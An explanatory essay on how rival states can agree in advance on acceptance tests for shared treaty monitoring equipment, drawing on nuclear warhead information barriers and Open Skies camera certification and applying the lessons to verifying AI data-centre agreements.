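# Agreeing in advance on tests for treaty monitoring equipment, from nuclear warheads to AI

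## Why shared monitoring equipment needs two kinds of approval

Treaty monitoring equipment is the hardware and software one state uses to check that another is keeping an agreement. It includes radiation detectors, cameras and seals, and the computers that turn their signals into results. The host is the party whose site, weapons or computers are being inspected. The inspector, often called the monitoring party in arms-control papers, is the party that checks the host's declarations. Both have to rely on the same equipment, sometimes a single device, and each has its own reasons to distrust it. Most experience with this problem comes from nuclear arms control, and researchers now ask how much of it applies to agreements about artificial intelligence.

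In a typical case, a treaty obliges the host country to dismantle some of its nuclear warheads. The host presents a sealed container and declares that it holds a warhead. The inspector wants to confirm this, since the host could fill the container with scrap metal and keep the real warhead. But the host may not open the container, because the contents would reveal how it designs its weapons. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, says the crux of treaty monitoring is that the inspector must verify the declaration without observing anything sensitive.

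Inspecting warheads would be fairly routine if the measurements could be shared. Instruments that measure gamma rays, neutrons or heat are already used to identify what is in a drum of nuclear waste, and the host and the inspector can read the numbers together. When the same instrument measures a warhead, the numbers may be secret. Designers therefore surround it with an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that releases only an agreed, non-secret result, such as a green lamp that lights when the container holds more than an agreed quantity of plutonium. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that a barrier that is good at protecting the host's secrets is just as good at keeping from the inspector the information that would confirm the declaration.

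### Certification and authentication

Whether the lamp is worth anything depends on the box behind it, and the two parties search that box for different faults.

Certification is how the host satisfies itself that the equipment is safe to use and reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed. Authentication is how the inspector satisfies itself that the equipment works as specified and gives true results. The host rarely leaves certification to one person's judgement. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, 2019), a Sandia National Laboratories paper, lists facility safety, physical security and information security as separate interests within the host party, and the equipment has to satisfy all of them.

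Suppose the inspector builds the box and brings it to the storage building. The inspector knows every part of it and would trust its lamp. But the host sees foreign electronics next to a warhead, and they might include a transmitter or a memory chip that keeps the full measurement. Even a box with nothing hidden in it can reveal information about the warhead. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) gives the example of counting time. If the detector collects its radiation spectrum quickly, the source must be strong, so anyone who times the measurement learns something about the warhead.

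If the host builds the box, the worry about leaks mostly goes away, because the host chose the parts and can keep the box afterwards. But the green lamp the inspector sees was then wired by the party that benefits if it turns green every time. The inspector can't tell from the lamp whether a detector or a timer controls it.

MacArthur and colleagues find that the two approvals mostly favor the same design. Nearly all the design principles they list serve both parties, including simple and modular construction, parts that both sides can inspect, minimal functions, and documentation complete enough for an outsider to build a copy. Each party also wants to exclude "black boxes" supplied by the other, meaning any mechanical, electrical or procedural element that it does not fully understand. Brotz reduces both approvals to the requirement that the equipment do what the parties agreed it should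 do and nothing else. The host fears an extra function that gives away secrets, while the inspector fears one that fakes compliance.

So host and inspector can often agree on a design. They find it harder to agree on the physical device, because whoever was last alone with it could have tampered with it.

### Why ordinary product approval does not solve this

Drivers trust the display on a petrol pump because a public office has tested and sealed the pump. This works because the office has no stake in the sale, most faults come from wear or error, and the law can deal with the occasional dishonest petrol station. Two rival states that sign a treaty have no such neutral tester, and they cannot assume that most faults will be accidental or that the law can deal with cheating.

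In a disarmament treaty between two states, each state checks the other, and no central authority can approve the monitoring equipment for both, so each has to reach its own verdict on it. Brotz compares this with two other fields that need trustworthy sensors. In physical security, one party owns the site and the sensors and defends them against everybody else. In international nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, a central authority confirms the declarations of a treaty's many members. MacArthur and colleagues allow for a trilateral agreement in which a body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency takes over some or all of the inspector's duties. That would change who authenticates the equipment, but the host would still have to certify it, because the host must protect its secrets from the agency as well as from the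 other state.

Either party may also be the attacker, which undermines ordinary testing. A product test shows only how a device behaves during the test. Tolk warns that it will not reveal a "hidden switch", a feature that lets an adversary make the equipment perform correctly under test and give altered results in real use. In the storage building, the box could pass every trial with known samples and still show green for a container of scrap once somebody has set the switch. Accidental faults are not timed to avoid tests, so testing can be enough for manufacturers but not for treaty partners. The inspector also needs to know how the box works inside.

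Buying an ordinary commercial instrument helps less than one might hope, even though neither government made it. Brotz argues that equipment counts as coming from whichever party last had sole control of it. If the host buys a detector from a catalogue and has it ready when the inspectors arrive, they must treat it as the host's own, because the host had weeks alone with it. Software makes tampering harder to detect, because visual inspection or an X-ray can show that nobody has changed the construction of a simple device but can't reveal an altered program.

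This leads to the problem of the last look. The inspector wants to examine the box in private immediately before the measurement, so that the host has no chance to tamper with it afterwards. The host wants the same, for fear that the inspector will use its private session to add something. Whoever goes last can rely on its own examination, but the other party's, whether the host's certification or the inspector's authentication, is then out of date. Repeating the examinations doesn't solve this, because one party still has to go last. MacArthur and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to satisfy either party alone, but difficult to satisfy both. They propose that the host certify several identical copies, from which the inspector picks one at random.

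Any arrangement of this kind needs a chain of custody, meaning the seals, guards and records that show nobody has altered an item since it was last checked. The host can maintain most of its custody with little extra effort because the equipment stays in its own guarded building, in its own country, while the inspector leaves at night. According to MacArthur and colleagues, it is extremely difficult for the inspector to maintain a chain of custody inside the host's facility, so the inspector depends on seals and enclosures that show signs of tampering. Tolk notes that once a system has measured a sensitive item, the inspector can no longer send it to its own laboratory. Any checks that require taking the equipment apart must therefore happen before that measurement.

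### How much confidence each party needs

The standard definitions appear to favour the host. MacArthur and colleagues write that the host requires total confidence in certification, while the inspector requires only "appropriate" confidence in authentication. A host has reason to insist on this, because it cannot take back a warhead design once the other side has seen it, whereas an inspector who is unsure about one reading may have other evidence. But if the host may always demand more secrecy and the inspector must always accept what is left, the equipment's lamp could end up giving the inspector very little information.

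The paper offers two reasons why the relationship is less lopsided than this. One is reciprocity. Under most arms-control agreements, each party acts as both host and inspector, so a host that makes authentication needlessly hard can expect the same treatment when its own inspectors travel. The other is the mutual veto. Either party can reject the equipment's design, so a system will be used only if it meets the needs of both, and the inspector decides what counts as "appropriate".

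Reciprocity seems the weaker of the two. It restrains a host that expects to keep the treaty and wants its own inspections to go well, but it does much less to restrain one that has already decided to cheat, which is the host the inspector worries about. The paper explicitly sets this case aside by assuming that both parties are committed to the agreement. Reciprocity also depends on the parties swapping roles. Brotz points out that in a treaty with many members a party may inspect without ever being a host, and the threat of equal treatment means little between parties that never swap roles.

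The veto is more reliable because it does not depend on anybody's goodwill. The inspector can use it to refuse a design during negotiations, but once the equipment arrives, the host has the advantage of location. The veto therefore protects the inspector only if the inspector can later confirm, on the host's premises, that the equipment matches the design it accepted.

### The same problem in a data centre

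An agreement on AI would raise the same difficulties. Suppose two rival states agree on rules for their large data centres, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a single AI model. Each would want evidence that the other complies, but would refuse to expose its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the data of customers who use the same machines. The state with the data centre is the host (AI papers call it the prover), and the state that wants the evidence is the inspector (the verifier). Any device that records or analyses what the computers do, for instance by copying the traffic on the network cables, would need certification by the host and authentication by the inspector.

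The stakes for the host are arguably higher with an AI model than with a warhead, because someone who copies the model's weights has the model itself, while someone who learns a warhead's design still has to build one.

Diplomacy on AI has not yet come close to shared monitoring equipment. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty, and that the American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks. China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*,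 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next round of the dialogue due in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these arrangements are not arms control because they have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. She classifies them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

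The November diplomacy added little that an inspector could check. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the item closest to shared equipment, but exchanging methods that each country uses on its own models is far from agreeing on tests for a device that will sit in the other's data centre. Donald Trump and Xi met on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer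 China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

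As of early December 2026, no announced agreement between the United States and China calls for data centre inspections or shared monitoring equipment. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, however, Chinese and Western researchers discuss how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that a rival could check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They group the ways of checking into those based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure. They say these mechanisms vary in maturity, and they want the two countries to pursue research and development on them in a form that both can trust.

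Negotiators may therefore have to discuss equipment that nobody has finished building. They could wait and argue over each device when it arrives, with both parties free to refuse it. Or they could start with the tests. If both approvals require only showing that a device does what the parties agreed and nothing more, the parties could write down in advance how to show that. Each such test, with a method and a pass mark, is an acceptance criterion. Admission is the formal decision that a piece of equipment may be used under the agreement. Can two rivals fix the acceptance criteria before the equipment exists, so that passing them is enough for admission?

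## Writing requirements both sides can test

Brotz's rule requires that the equipment show the agreed functions and have no others. The parties can check the first requirement with a functional test, which checks that a device gives the right answer on inputs whose true answer is known. They put a sample whose contents they both know into the box, start a measurement and see which lamp lights. If the box shows green for plutonium and red for a block of steel, it has the agreed function, at least for those samples on that day.

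The second half is much harder to test, because it covers everything the box might do under conditions nobody has thought to try. Suppose the box has four control buttons and a hidden switch that makes it show green for anything once somebody presses the buttons in a particular ten-press sequence. There are 4¹⁰ possible sequences, slightly more than a million. If each trial ends with an hour's measurement, trying them all would take about 120 years, and the inspector would still know nothing about other triggers, such as a date or a radio signal. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) therefore limits functional tests to finding equipment that is badly designed, wrongly built or broken.

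So both parties have to look inside the box, but that helps only if they know what should be there. An engineer who finds a data port on a circuit board can't call it an extra function unless someone has written down which connections the box should have. Brotz therefore starts with a specific and complete list of requirements, so that the agreement forbids any function not on the list. The parties check the design against the list, then check the built device against the design, stage by stage.

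Negotiators have to write the list of requirements before engineers design the equipment. If the engineers build first, the negotiators will describe the existing device, and a port that somebody added for convenience, or with bad intent, becomes an agreed function. Whiteson and MacArthur (1999), in *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, put requirements before specification, construction and use for a system that American laboratories were preparing to show to Russian officials. They define a functional requirement as a function the system must perform, not the recommended way of performing it. By that definition, "no secret data may reach the display" belongs on the list, but "use an optical fibre" does not.

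It is difficult to make the requirements complete. A warhead detector's main function can be stated in one sentence, but the equipment also has to start up, calibrate itself, measure background radiation and report its own faults. It may also need regular coolant refills. If the requirements omit the refills, this routine maintenance becomes a violation on a strict reading, but if they simply allow "maintenance", they permit almost anything. Whiteson and MacArthur list error handling and maintenance as two of eight areas of requirements, and they treat any maintenance that crosses the information barrier as a possible way for secrets to leak.

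Brotz concedes that comparing a device's functions with a list usually leaves some doubt, and that many of the tools needed don't exist yet. This is a strong reason to keep the list short. Kouzes and Fuller call unnecessary functions "extremely expensive", because each function adds to the cost of authenticating the device.

### Turning a secret measurement into a yes or no

No instrument can directly measure whether a container holds a warhead, so designers replace that requirement with attributes. An attribute is a yes-or-no property derived from a secret measurement, usually by comparing the measured quantity with an agreed threshold. The equipment outputs only the result of the comparison.

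Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, sets four conditions for a useful attribute. It should help separate the items the agreement covers from those it excludes, and the equipment must be able to measure it in a reasonable time. The parties must be able to negotiate about it, which they can't do if its very existence is classified. The measurement should also put as little secret information at risk as possible. Gallium failed on the second condition. Weapon makers are publicly known to add gallium to plutonium metal to stabilise it, so its presence would have been a helpful sign. But the American team could not find a clear trace of it in the radiation from plutonium pieces known to contain it, so they dropped the attribute.

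The isotope ratio worked better. Plutonium atoms come in several isotopes, which differ in weight. Weapons plutonium is mostly plutonium-239 with a little plutonium-240, while "reactor-grade" plutonium has about a quarter as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own fixed energies, and many of these rays pass through the wall of a storage container. The box analyzes only energies from 630 to 670 kiloelectronvolts, where plutonium-240 produces a peak at 642.5 and plutonium-239 produces one at 646.0. Software measures the size of the two peaks, corrects for how strongly each isotope emits at that energy, and calculates the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. If the ratio is below 0.1, the lamp turns green.

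*Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001), which specifies a device for Russia's plutonium store at Mayak, describes an unclassified test sphere. The sphere weighs 2.2 kilograms and consists of 93.5% plutonium-239 and 6.0% plutonium-240, so its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.064. Johnson expects a short measurement to be wrong by perhaps 10%, so the box might read anything between 0.058 and 0.071. Reactor-grade plutonium, with a true ratio of about 0.25, would read 0.225 at the lowest. Neither reading would come near a threshold of 0.1, but if the threshold were 0.07, the sphere would occasionally fail.

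Many thresholds would have worked physically, but secrecy limited the designers' choice. The United States has an unclassified definition of weapons-grade plutonium, but Russia treats its own as sensitive, and a threshold set at the Russian limit would have revealed it. The designers chose a ratio of 0.1 because it is not based on either country's definition. According to MacArthur and colleagues' Mayak specification, the two governments agreed to treat plutonium below that ratio as weapons-quality.

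A threshold is therefore public, and the parties have to choose one they can safely reveal. With a threshold of 0.1, the inspector learns whether an item's ratio is above or below 0.1, but not whether it is 0.03 or 0.09. Other material can also pass. A lump with 9% plutonium-240 and 91% plutonium-239 has a ratio of 0.099 and gets the same green lamp as the sphere. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) makes the general point that a threshold spares the host from declaring the true value, but no longer singles out warheads if it is too far from that value.

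The threshold must also be fixed. If the inspector could change it and measure the same item again, they could narrow down the secret number with a handful of yes-or-no answers. The Mayak specification prevents this by requiring the computers to start from memory that nobody can rewrite and that holds all the constants.

The mass attribute also uses the ratio. Plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously at a known rate, 473.5 per second in each gram. If the neutron count implies about 62,500 splits per second, the container holds roughly 132 grams of plutonium-240, and with a ratio of 0.064 that means about 2.2 kilograms of plutonium in all. The system that the Americans demonstrated in August 2000 compared the total with a threshold of 500 grams, as White records in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (2012). The United States had already declassified the statement that every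 plutonium core in its weapons contains at least that much, so the threshold revealed nothing new. Göttsche and Kirchner, who found little published on why designers chose particular attributes, suggest that they may also have set the threshold low to keep genuine warheads from failing when undeclared shielding makes the measured mass too low.

A 500-gram threshold is a weak test on its own. A host could cut the 2.2-kilogram sphere into four 550-gram pieces, each of which would pass. The demonstration system also tested five other attributes, including symmetry to within 15%. A rough quarter of a sphere should fail the symmetry test, but pieces recast as small balls might pass.

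### What each party needs from the design

Attributes describe what the box should report, but the parties also have to agree on what may be inside it. In their 2012 paper, MacArthur and colleagues start from fourteen design principles. Each party has two that matter only to it, which leaves ten shared principles, such as simplicity and open design.

The two parties often want the same thing for opposite reasons. For example, both want shielding against stray signals, the host to keep data from getting out and the inspector to block remote commands that could operate a hidden switch. The mutual ban on black boxes is stricter than a ban on harmful parts, because it excludes even a harmless module if one party doesn't fully understand it.

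Two principles serve only the host. The box must contain nothing secret when it is powered down, and it must release nothing secret if it breaks. The Mayak specification makes the first principle checkable. The computers may have no rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power, except a small amount for system settings, and opening an access door cuts the power. The inspector doesn't need this rule and may even be worse off because of it, since nobody can go back to the data behind a disputed red lamp.

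Protection against unauthorised access and features that reveal tampering matter mainly to the inspector, because the host already guards the building. To meet the inspector's needs, the Mayak specification requires cabinets with unpainted outer surfaces, presumably because fresh paint could hide a repair. It also requires places for several seals on everything that opens.

According to MacArthur and colleagues, neither party would actively oppose the principles that serve only the other, so negotiators could put all fourteen principles in one document. However, this is the judgement of three designers at an American laboratory.

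### Performance, design and process criteria

The requirements for the Mayak device fall into three kinds, although its designers did not sort them this way.

| Kind of criterion | What it covers | Examples from the Mayak specification |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the device must measure, and how well | The expected material passes the thresholds by a margin of three standard deviations; a measurement takes no more than an hour; the device runs for 100 hours at the factory without a failure |
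| Design | What the device may contain | Almost no rewritable memory that survives a loss of power; red and green lights as the only output while a secret item is inside |
| Process | How people make and handle the device | The contractor builds two identical systems, and the American side picks one at random for Mayak; the contractor hands over the source code and the instructions for building the software from it |

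Process criteria are the easiest to write before a tool exists, because they depend least on technology. A rule that the builder makes two copies and the other party chooses between them works for a radiation detector or a camera. Some of these rules have to come early, because a developer who kept no design records can't supply them later. Kouzes and Fuller grade authentication from 0 to 4, with level 1 as the minimum for any monitoring equipment and level 3 as the preferred standard. For a high grade, the inspector's experts must tell the developer before work begins what evidence they will need.

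How early the parties can write a design criterion depends on how specific it is. They can forbid secret data in a powered-down device before anyone has chosen a detector. But the Mayak specification also allows no more than six helium-3 tubes (a type of neutron detector) per preamplifier, and someone could write that rule only after settling on helium-3 tubes.

Parties can write performance criteria early, but they usually set the numbers later. Whiteson and MacArthur's requirements name six plutonium attributes without giving a figure for any. One concerns oxide, because a weapon component contains plutonium metal, not oxide. Johnson explains that no radiation measurement can prove directly that plutonium of unknown shape is metal, so the team tested for the absence of oxide instead. One sign of oxide is an excess of neutrons. Theory predicts the size of this excess for pure oxide, but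 impurities, grain size and moisture change it, so the team had to measure samples of oxide and metal before it could set a threshold. Even the Mayak specification, which its designers wrote after the 2000 demonstration, leaves the mass threshold to be determined.

A design rule can exclude better tools. Kouzes and Fuller knowingly accept some of this loss when they suggest that an older, simpler processor may be preferable to a more powerful one. Other exclusions are harder to foresee. The Mayak specification requires identical processors in all the device's computers, so that any one can replace another. A few years later, American designers built a system in which a single 8-bit microcontroller compared the results with the thresholds, a job that earlier systems had given to a general-purpose computer. White counts this as an improvement because the chip is much simpler. On a plain reading,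 the Mayak rule would have excluded this design unless the same chip could also analyse the detector data.

The same system, which the Americans built between 2005 and 2008, shows the weakness of performance rules. Its designers wanted to see how far they could get with commercial products. It used a version of Windows XP and started from a disc holding about 400 megabytes, whereas the software in each computer of the 2000 system would roughly have fitted on a floppy disk. White reports extensive tests on a wide range of plutonium sources, so the system may well have satisfied a purely performance-based standard. But he also concludes that commercial products made it easier to build and harder to authenticate, because they tend to have extra functions and their makers rarely publish the designs. White mentions no hidden function in the system, but a performance test would not have found one.

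People can follow a process rule exactly and still produce a bad device. For example, choosing at random between two copies protects the inspector if somebody has tampered with one of them, but not if the design has a fault, because both copies will have it. An agreement would therefore need all three kinds of criterion.

It would also need to word them so that a test can show whether the device complies. The Mayak specification distinguishes firm requirements ("shall") from highly desirable features ("will") and desirable ones ("may"), but some of the firm requirements have no pass mark. An engineer can check whether a computer starts from memory that cannot be rewritten, whereas whether its software is "as simple as possible" is a matter of opinion. A party looking for a reason to refuse the device could always imagine a simpler program. Another clause requires that the host country "be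 convinced" that the detector systems protect its secrets, which again gives the host a veto.

The provisional schedule for Mayak placed the factory test plan after the final design. The contractor was to deliver that design 110 working days after the start of the contract and finish buying parts by day 165. Its first draft of the test plan was also due on day 165, the final version on day 195, and the end of factory testing on day 235. The parties would have agreed on the requirements before the design, but not on how to test them until the contractor had bought the parts. If they had then disagreed about what counted as a pass, changing the device would have been expensive.

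## Setting a numerical pass mark

The states that negotiated the Open Skies Treaty agreed on how to test a camera almost ten years before any aircraft had to pass the test. The treaty allows its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military sites. Members of NATO and of the former Warsaw Pact signed it in March 1992, and it entered into force in January 2002. The state being flown over is called the host, and the state that asked for the flight is called the inspector.

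Under the Open Skies Treaty, the host worries that the photographs will be too detailed. Spitzer's *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (2018) explains that the negotiators wanted images sharp enough to identify a military vehicle in general terms, but not sharp enough to show details such as the antenna on a tank. They therefore capped the sharpness of every sensor. The treaty (Government of Canada, *Treaty On Open Skies*, 2002) expresses sharpness as ground resolution, the smallest distance between two objects on the ground at which an observer can still tell them apart. A smaller number means a sharper image.

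The treaty left the details of measurement to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, a body in Vienna on which all the treaty's members sit. *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim* (2002), published in the Tractatenblad, the official Dutch treaty series, records when the Commission adopted each method.

| Sensor | Sharpest resolution allowed | Date of the agreed measuring method |
|---|---|---|
| Film cameras | 30 centimetres | June 29, 1992 |
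| Video cameras | 30 centimetres | October 6, 1994 |
| Infra-red scanners | 50 centimetres | October 6, 1994 |
| Imaging radar | 3 metres | December 10, 1992 |

A cap on sharpness protects only the host. The treaty also lets the host insist on supplying the aircraft, and a host that does so would gain from bad cameras. The Commission therefore adopted a minimum standard for aircraft that hosts supply, on the same day as the film camera test. One camera must achieve a resolution of 30 centimetres from a height of at least 8,000 metres, and a set of three others must achieve it from a height somewhere between 1,000 and 2,600 metres. The same measuring method applies to both the cap and the minimum.

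### The limit depends on the measuring method

A 30-centimetre limit on image resolution can mean two things. Inspectors measure resolution by photographing black bars on a white background and finding the narrowest bars they can separate. The treaty's technical annex, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty*, counts the width of one bar, while specialists in aerial photography usually count the bar and the gap next to it. Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004), in *Open Skies*, point out that the treaty's 30 centimetres is 60 centimetres by the usual convention, and that many participants were disappointed when they learned this. If the annex had not defined the term, an inspector could have used the specialists' convention to argue for cameras that separate 15-centimetre bars, which would have produced images twice as sharp.

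The treaty gives radar resolution by two methods. The same radar has a resolution of 3 metres when measured by the width of the blur that a single small reflector makes in the image, and 5 metres when measured by the smallest distance between two reflectors that an observer can tell apart.

The Commission also had to specify how to measure blur. Its method uses nine metal reflectors arranged in a square, with 100 to 120 metres between neighbours. Analysts fit a smooth curve to the signal from each reflector, measure the curve's width at 0.707 of its peak and average the nine results. They then check this shortcut against a more laborious calculation for one of the reflectors. If the two results differ by more than 5%, analysts must use the laborious method for all nine, so the parties agreed in advance which method would take precedence.

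### How the camera test works

For the camera test, the annex requires a target with groups of black and white bars that have a contrast of at least 5 to 1. Germany painted its target on folding aluminium sheets, with 19 pairs of black bars from 50 centimetres wide down to 6.25. The bars in each pair are about 11% narrower than those in the pair before, so the target has bars of 31.5 and 28.1 centimetres but none of exactly 30.

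The aircraft photographs the target on at least five passes, in clear daylight and at a recorded height. Technicians develop the film while observers from other states watch. Dunay and colleagues write that ten analysts from different countries then examine the negative through a magnifier, and each names the narrowest pair of bars he or she can just separate. The organisers drop the highest and lowest readings and average the other eight.

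Suppose one analyst names the 22.3-centimetre bars, five name the 25-centimetre bars, three name the 28.1-centimetre bars and one names the 31.5-centimetre bars. If the highest and lowest answers are dropped, the average is about 26.1 centimetres. The average can fall between the bar sizes on the target, and no single analyst, whether sharp-eyed or partisan, can move it very far.

A camera that separates 26-centimetre bars is too sharp at that height, but the same camera is acceptable if it flies higher. The test therefore produces a minimum flight height for the camera instead of a simple pass or fail. For each pass over the target, the Commission's formula is:

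minimum height = flight height × (30 ÷ measured resolution) × (0.4 ÷ measured contrast)^0.45

The final figure is the average over all the passes. If a camera at 1,000 metres separates 25-centimetre bars and the measured contrast is exactly 0.4, the last factor is 1 and the camera must fly no lower than 1,000 × 30/25 = 1,200 metres. With the ten analysts' average of 26.1 centimetres instead, the minimum would be about 1,150 metres.

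In this formula, contrast is the difference between the brightness of the white bars and that of the black bars, divided by the sum of the two. At the agreed value of 0.4, the white bars are about 2.3 times as bright as the black ones. Analysts measure the actual contrast from the film, using a strip of 21 known exposures that technicians put on it before the flight.

The correction is necessary because high-contrast bars are easier to separate, which makes a camera look sharper than it would at the agreed contrast. The Commission's text divides the agreed contrast by the measured contrast, so a high measured contrast lowers the minimum height. If the measured contrast in the example were 0.66, the last factor would be about 0.8 and the minimum would fall from 1,200 to about 960 metres. If the fraction were inverted, the minimum would rise to about 1,500 metres. The difference matters to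 the inspector because Dunay and colleagues consider it highly desirable that aircraft can fly under clouds at 800 to 1,000 metres.

The exponent of 0.45 comes from laboratory tests of several camera lenses, so the formula is an approximation. Dunay and colleagues report a criticism that it may be inadequate because haze and dust also affect resolution. They also cite American data that fit the formula well in clear weather, which the annex requires for the test. An approximation is good enough here because the formula's purpose is to give both parties the same answer from the same film.

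A pilot can't always fly at exactly the agreed minimum height, because air traffic rules may allow only certain altitudes and pressure altimeters are imprecise. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994) allows the resolution to differ from 30 centimetres by up to 5 centimetres if traffic rules force an aircraft onto a set altitude. According to Dunay and colleagues, the parties agreed in practice to tolerate anything from 25 to 35 centimetres. For the camera with a minimum height of 1,200 metres, that range corresponds to heights from 1,000 to 1,400 metres.

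A host that agreed to 30 centimetres therefore has to accept 25 on some flights. Without a written tolerance, almost any flight could have led to a dispute about compliance.

### Rehearsals before the treaty took effect

Russia, Belarus and Ukraine were slow to ratify the treaty, and its members used the delay to practise. Dunay and colleagues count some 350 trial flights from 1992 to the end of 2001, involving every signatory except Iceland and Kyrgyzstan. Members used some of the early flights to develop the tests. In October and November 1992, Denmark, Russia and Canada flew three very different radars over targets in Hungary, and the Commission adopted its radar method that December.

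The members also rehearsed approving whole aircraft. The treaty calls this "certification", meaning joint approval by the participating states rather than the host's private check that equipment is safe. In June 1997 Germany presented its aircraft to 40 observers from 20 countries, who could examine the aircraft, visit the target some 80 kilometres away and watch the analysis in the laboratory. Each combination of camera, film, filter and height needed its own test, because changing the film or filter changes the resolution. The aircraft flew over the target for about five hours on each of two days, and all 24 combinations passed.

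In a larger exercise in Bavaria in 2001, aircraft from five countries flew over two targets, one German and one French. All the cameras performed as expected, but the two targets gave minimum heights that differed by 20% because their bars had different spacing. If one target gives a minimum of 1,200 metres, the other gives 1,440. An aircraft at 1,200 metres then has a resolution of 30 centimetres by the first target and 25 by the second, so the choice of target alone can use up the whole tolerance for images sharper than 30 centimetres.

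The annex allowed this because it requires the bar widths to change in steps "sufficient to ensure accurate measurement" but gives no figure for the steps. Dunay and colleagues recommend that the parties agree on one type of target. In December 2001 the Commission settled for a rule that lets a state identify the target it will use. This prevents an argument on the day but doesn't make the results comparable.

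The rehearsals also revealed smaller problems. Some of the detailed instructions for handling sensors were impractical, and Dunay and colleagues suspected that some states' film laboratories might not meet the requirements. Working out an accurate minimum height took complicated procedures and a lot of training. Even so, the practice seems to have helped. The first real approvals took place between April and July 2002, and all the scheduled ones succeeded.

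The Russian Foreign Ministry stresses that the 30-centimetre limit applies equally to film and digital cameras. But the original test depended on a film negative, so the Commission had to develop new procedures for digital cameras. It adopted them in May 2010, and according to Spitzer the first digital system passed in 2014.

A good test could not protect the treaty from other disputes. Spitzer reports that treaty flights stopped in 2018 because Russia and Georgia disagreed over the status of territory, and that the United States at first withheld its signature from a new Russian aircraft that year without giving a public reason. The United States has since left the treaty, and Russia announced in January 2021 that it would begin withdrawing (European Leadership Network, *Open Skies in the Arctic*, 2021).

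### Pass marks for tools that give verdicts

A camera test produces a measurement, and everyone can see how far it is from the limit. A warhead detector with a red and a green lamp gives only a yes or no answer, which is either right or wrong. To set a pass mark for such a tool, the parties have to say how often it may miss a real warhead and how often it may mistake something else for one.

A tool's false alarm rate is the share of compliant cases it wrongly reports as violations, and its miss rate is the share of violations it fails to report. A false alarm hurts an honest host, which is accused of cheating, while a miss hurts the inspector. With a threshold of 0.07, the plutonium detector would sometimes fail the genuine test sphere, and with a threshold of 0.1, it will sometimes pass material with a ratio of 0.105, which should fail. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the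 other. A pass mark for only one rate is easy to meet, since a detector that passes everything raises no false alarms but misses every violation.

Even a low false alarm rate can make most accusations false. Suppose a host presents 1,000 containers, of which 995 hold warheads and five hold scrap. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10% will show red for about ten of the genuine containers and four or five of the fakes, so roughly two thirds of the red lamps are false accusations. The problem gets worse as checks become more numerous and violations rarer, which is serious for a monitor that screens thousands of computing jobs a day.

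The parties can reduce the number of false alarms by counting a red lamp only if a second measurement is also red. If the errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the 995 genuine containers will most likely produce no false alarm at all. But a fake now has to show red twice to be caught, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 19%. The parties must therefore specify whether the pass mark applies to a single measurement or to the whole procedure. The errors also may not be independent. If an unusual container wall caused the first red lamp, it will probably cause the second.

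### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the parties agree that a detector's false alarm rate must be below 1%. They test it on genuine items and it raises no false alarms. How many trials do they need before they can believe the rate is below 1%?

If a detector's true error rate were 1%, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error would be 0.99ⁿ. The parties want this chance to be below 5%, so that a detector with an error rate of 1% or more would probably have been caught. This is what it means to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The chance first falls below 5% at 299 trials, so the detector must complete 299 trials without an error. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is three divided by the error rate.

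At an hour per measurement, 299 trials take twelve and a half days of continuous work. To make the same claim about the miss rate, the parties need another 299 trials on known fakes. Showing that an error rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials, or some 340 years with one machine, so no treaty can require that level of proof from trials of a slow instrument.

A rule that allows no errors can also fail good equipment. A detector with a true error rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the pass mark, would fail about a quarter of the time because it made at least one mistake in 299 trials. The parties could instead run 473 trials and allow one error. A bad detector would be no more likely to pass, but the good detector would fail only about 8% of the time. The extra week of testing may be worth it, especially if a failed test would cause a political dispute.

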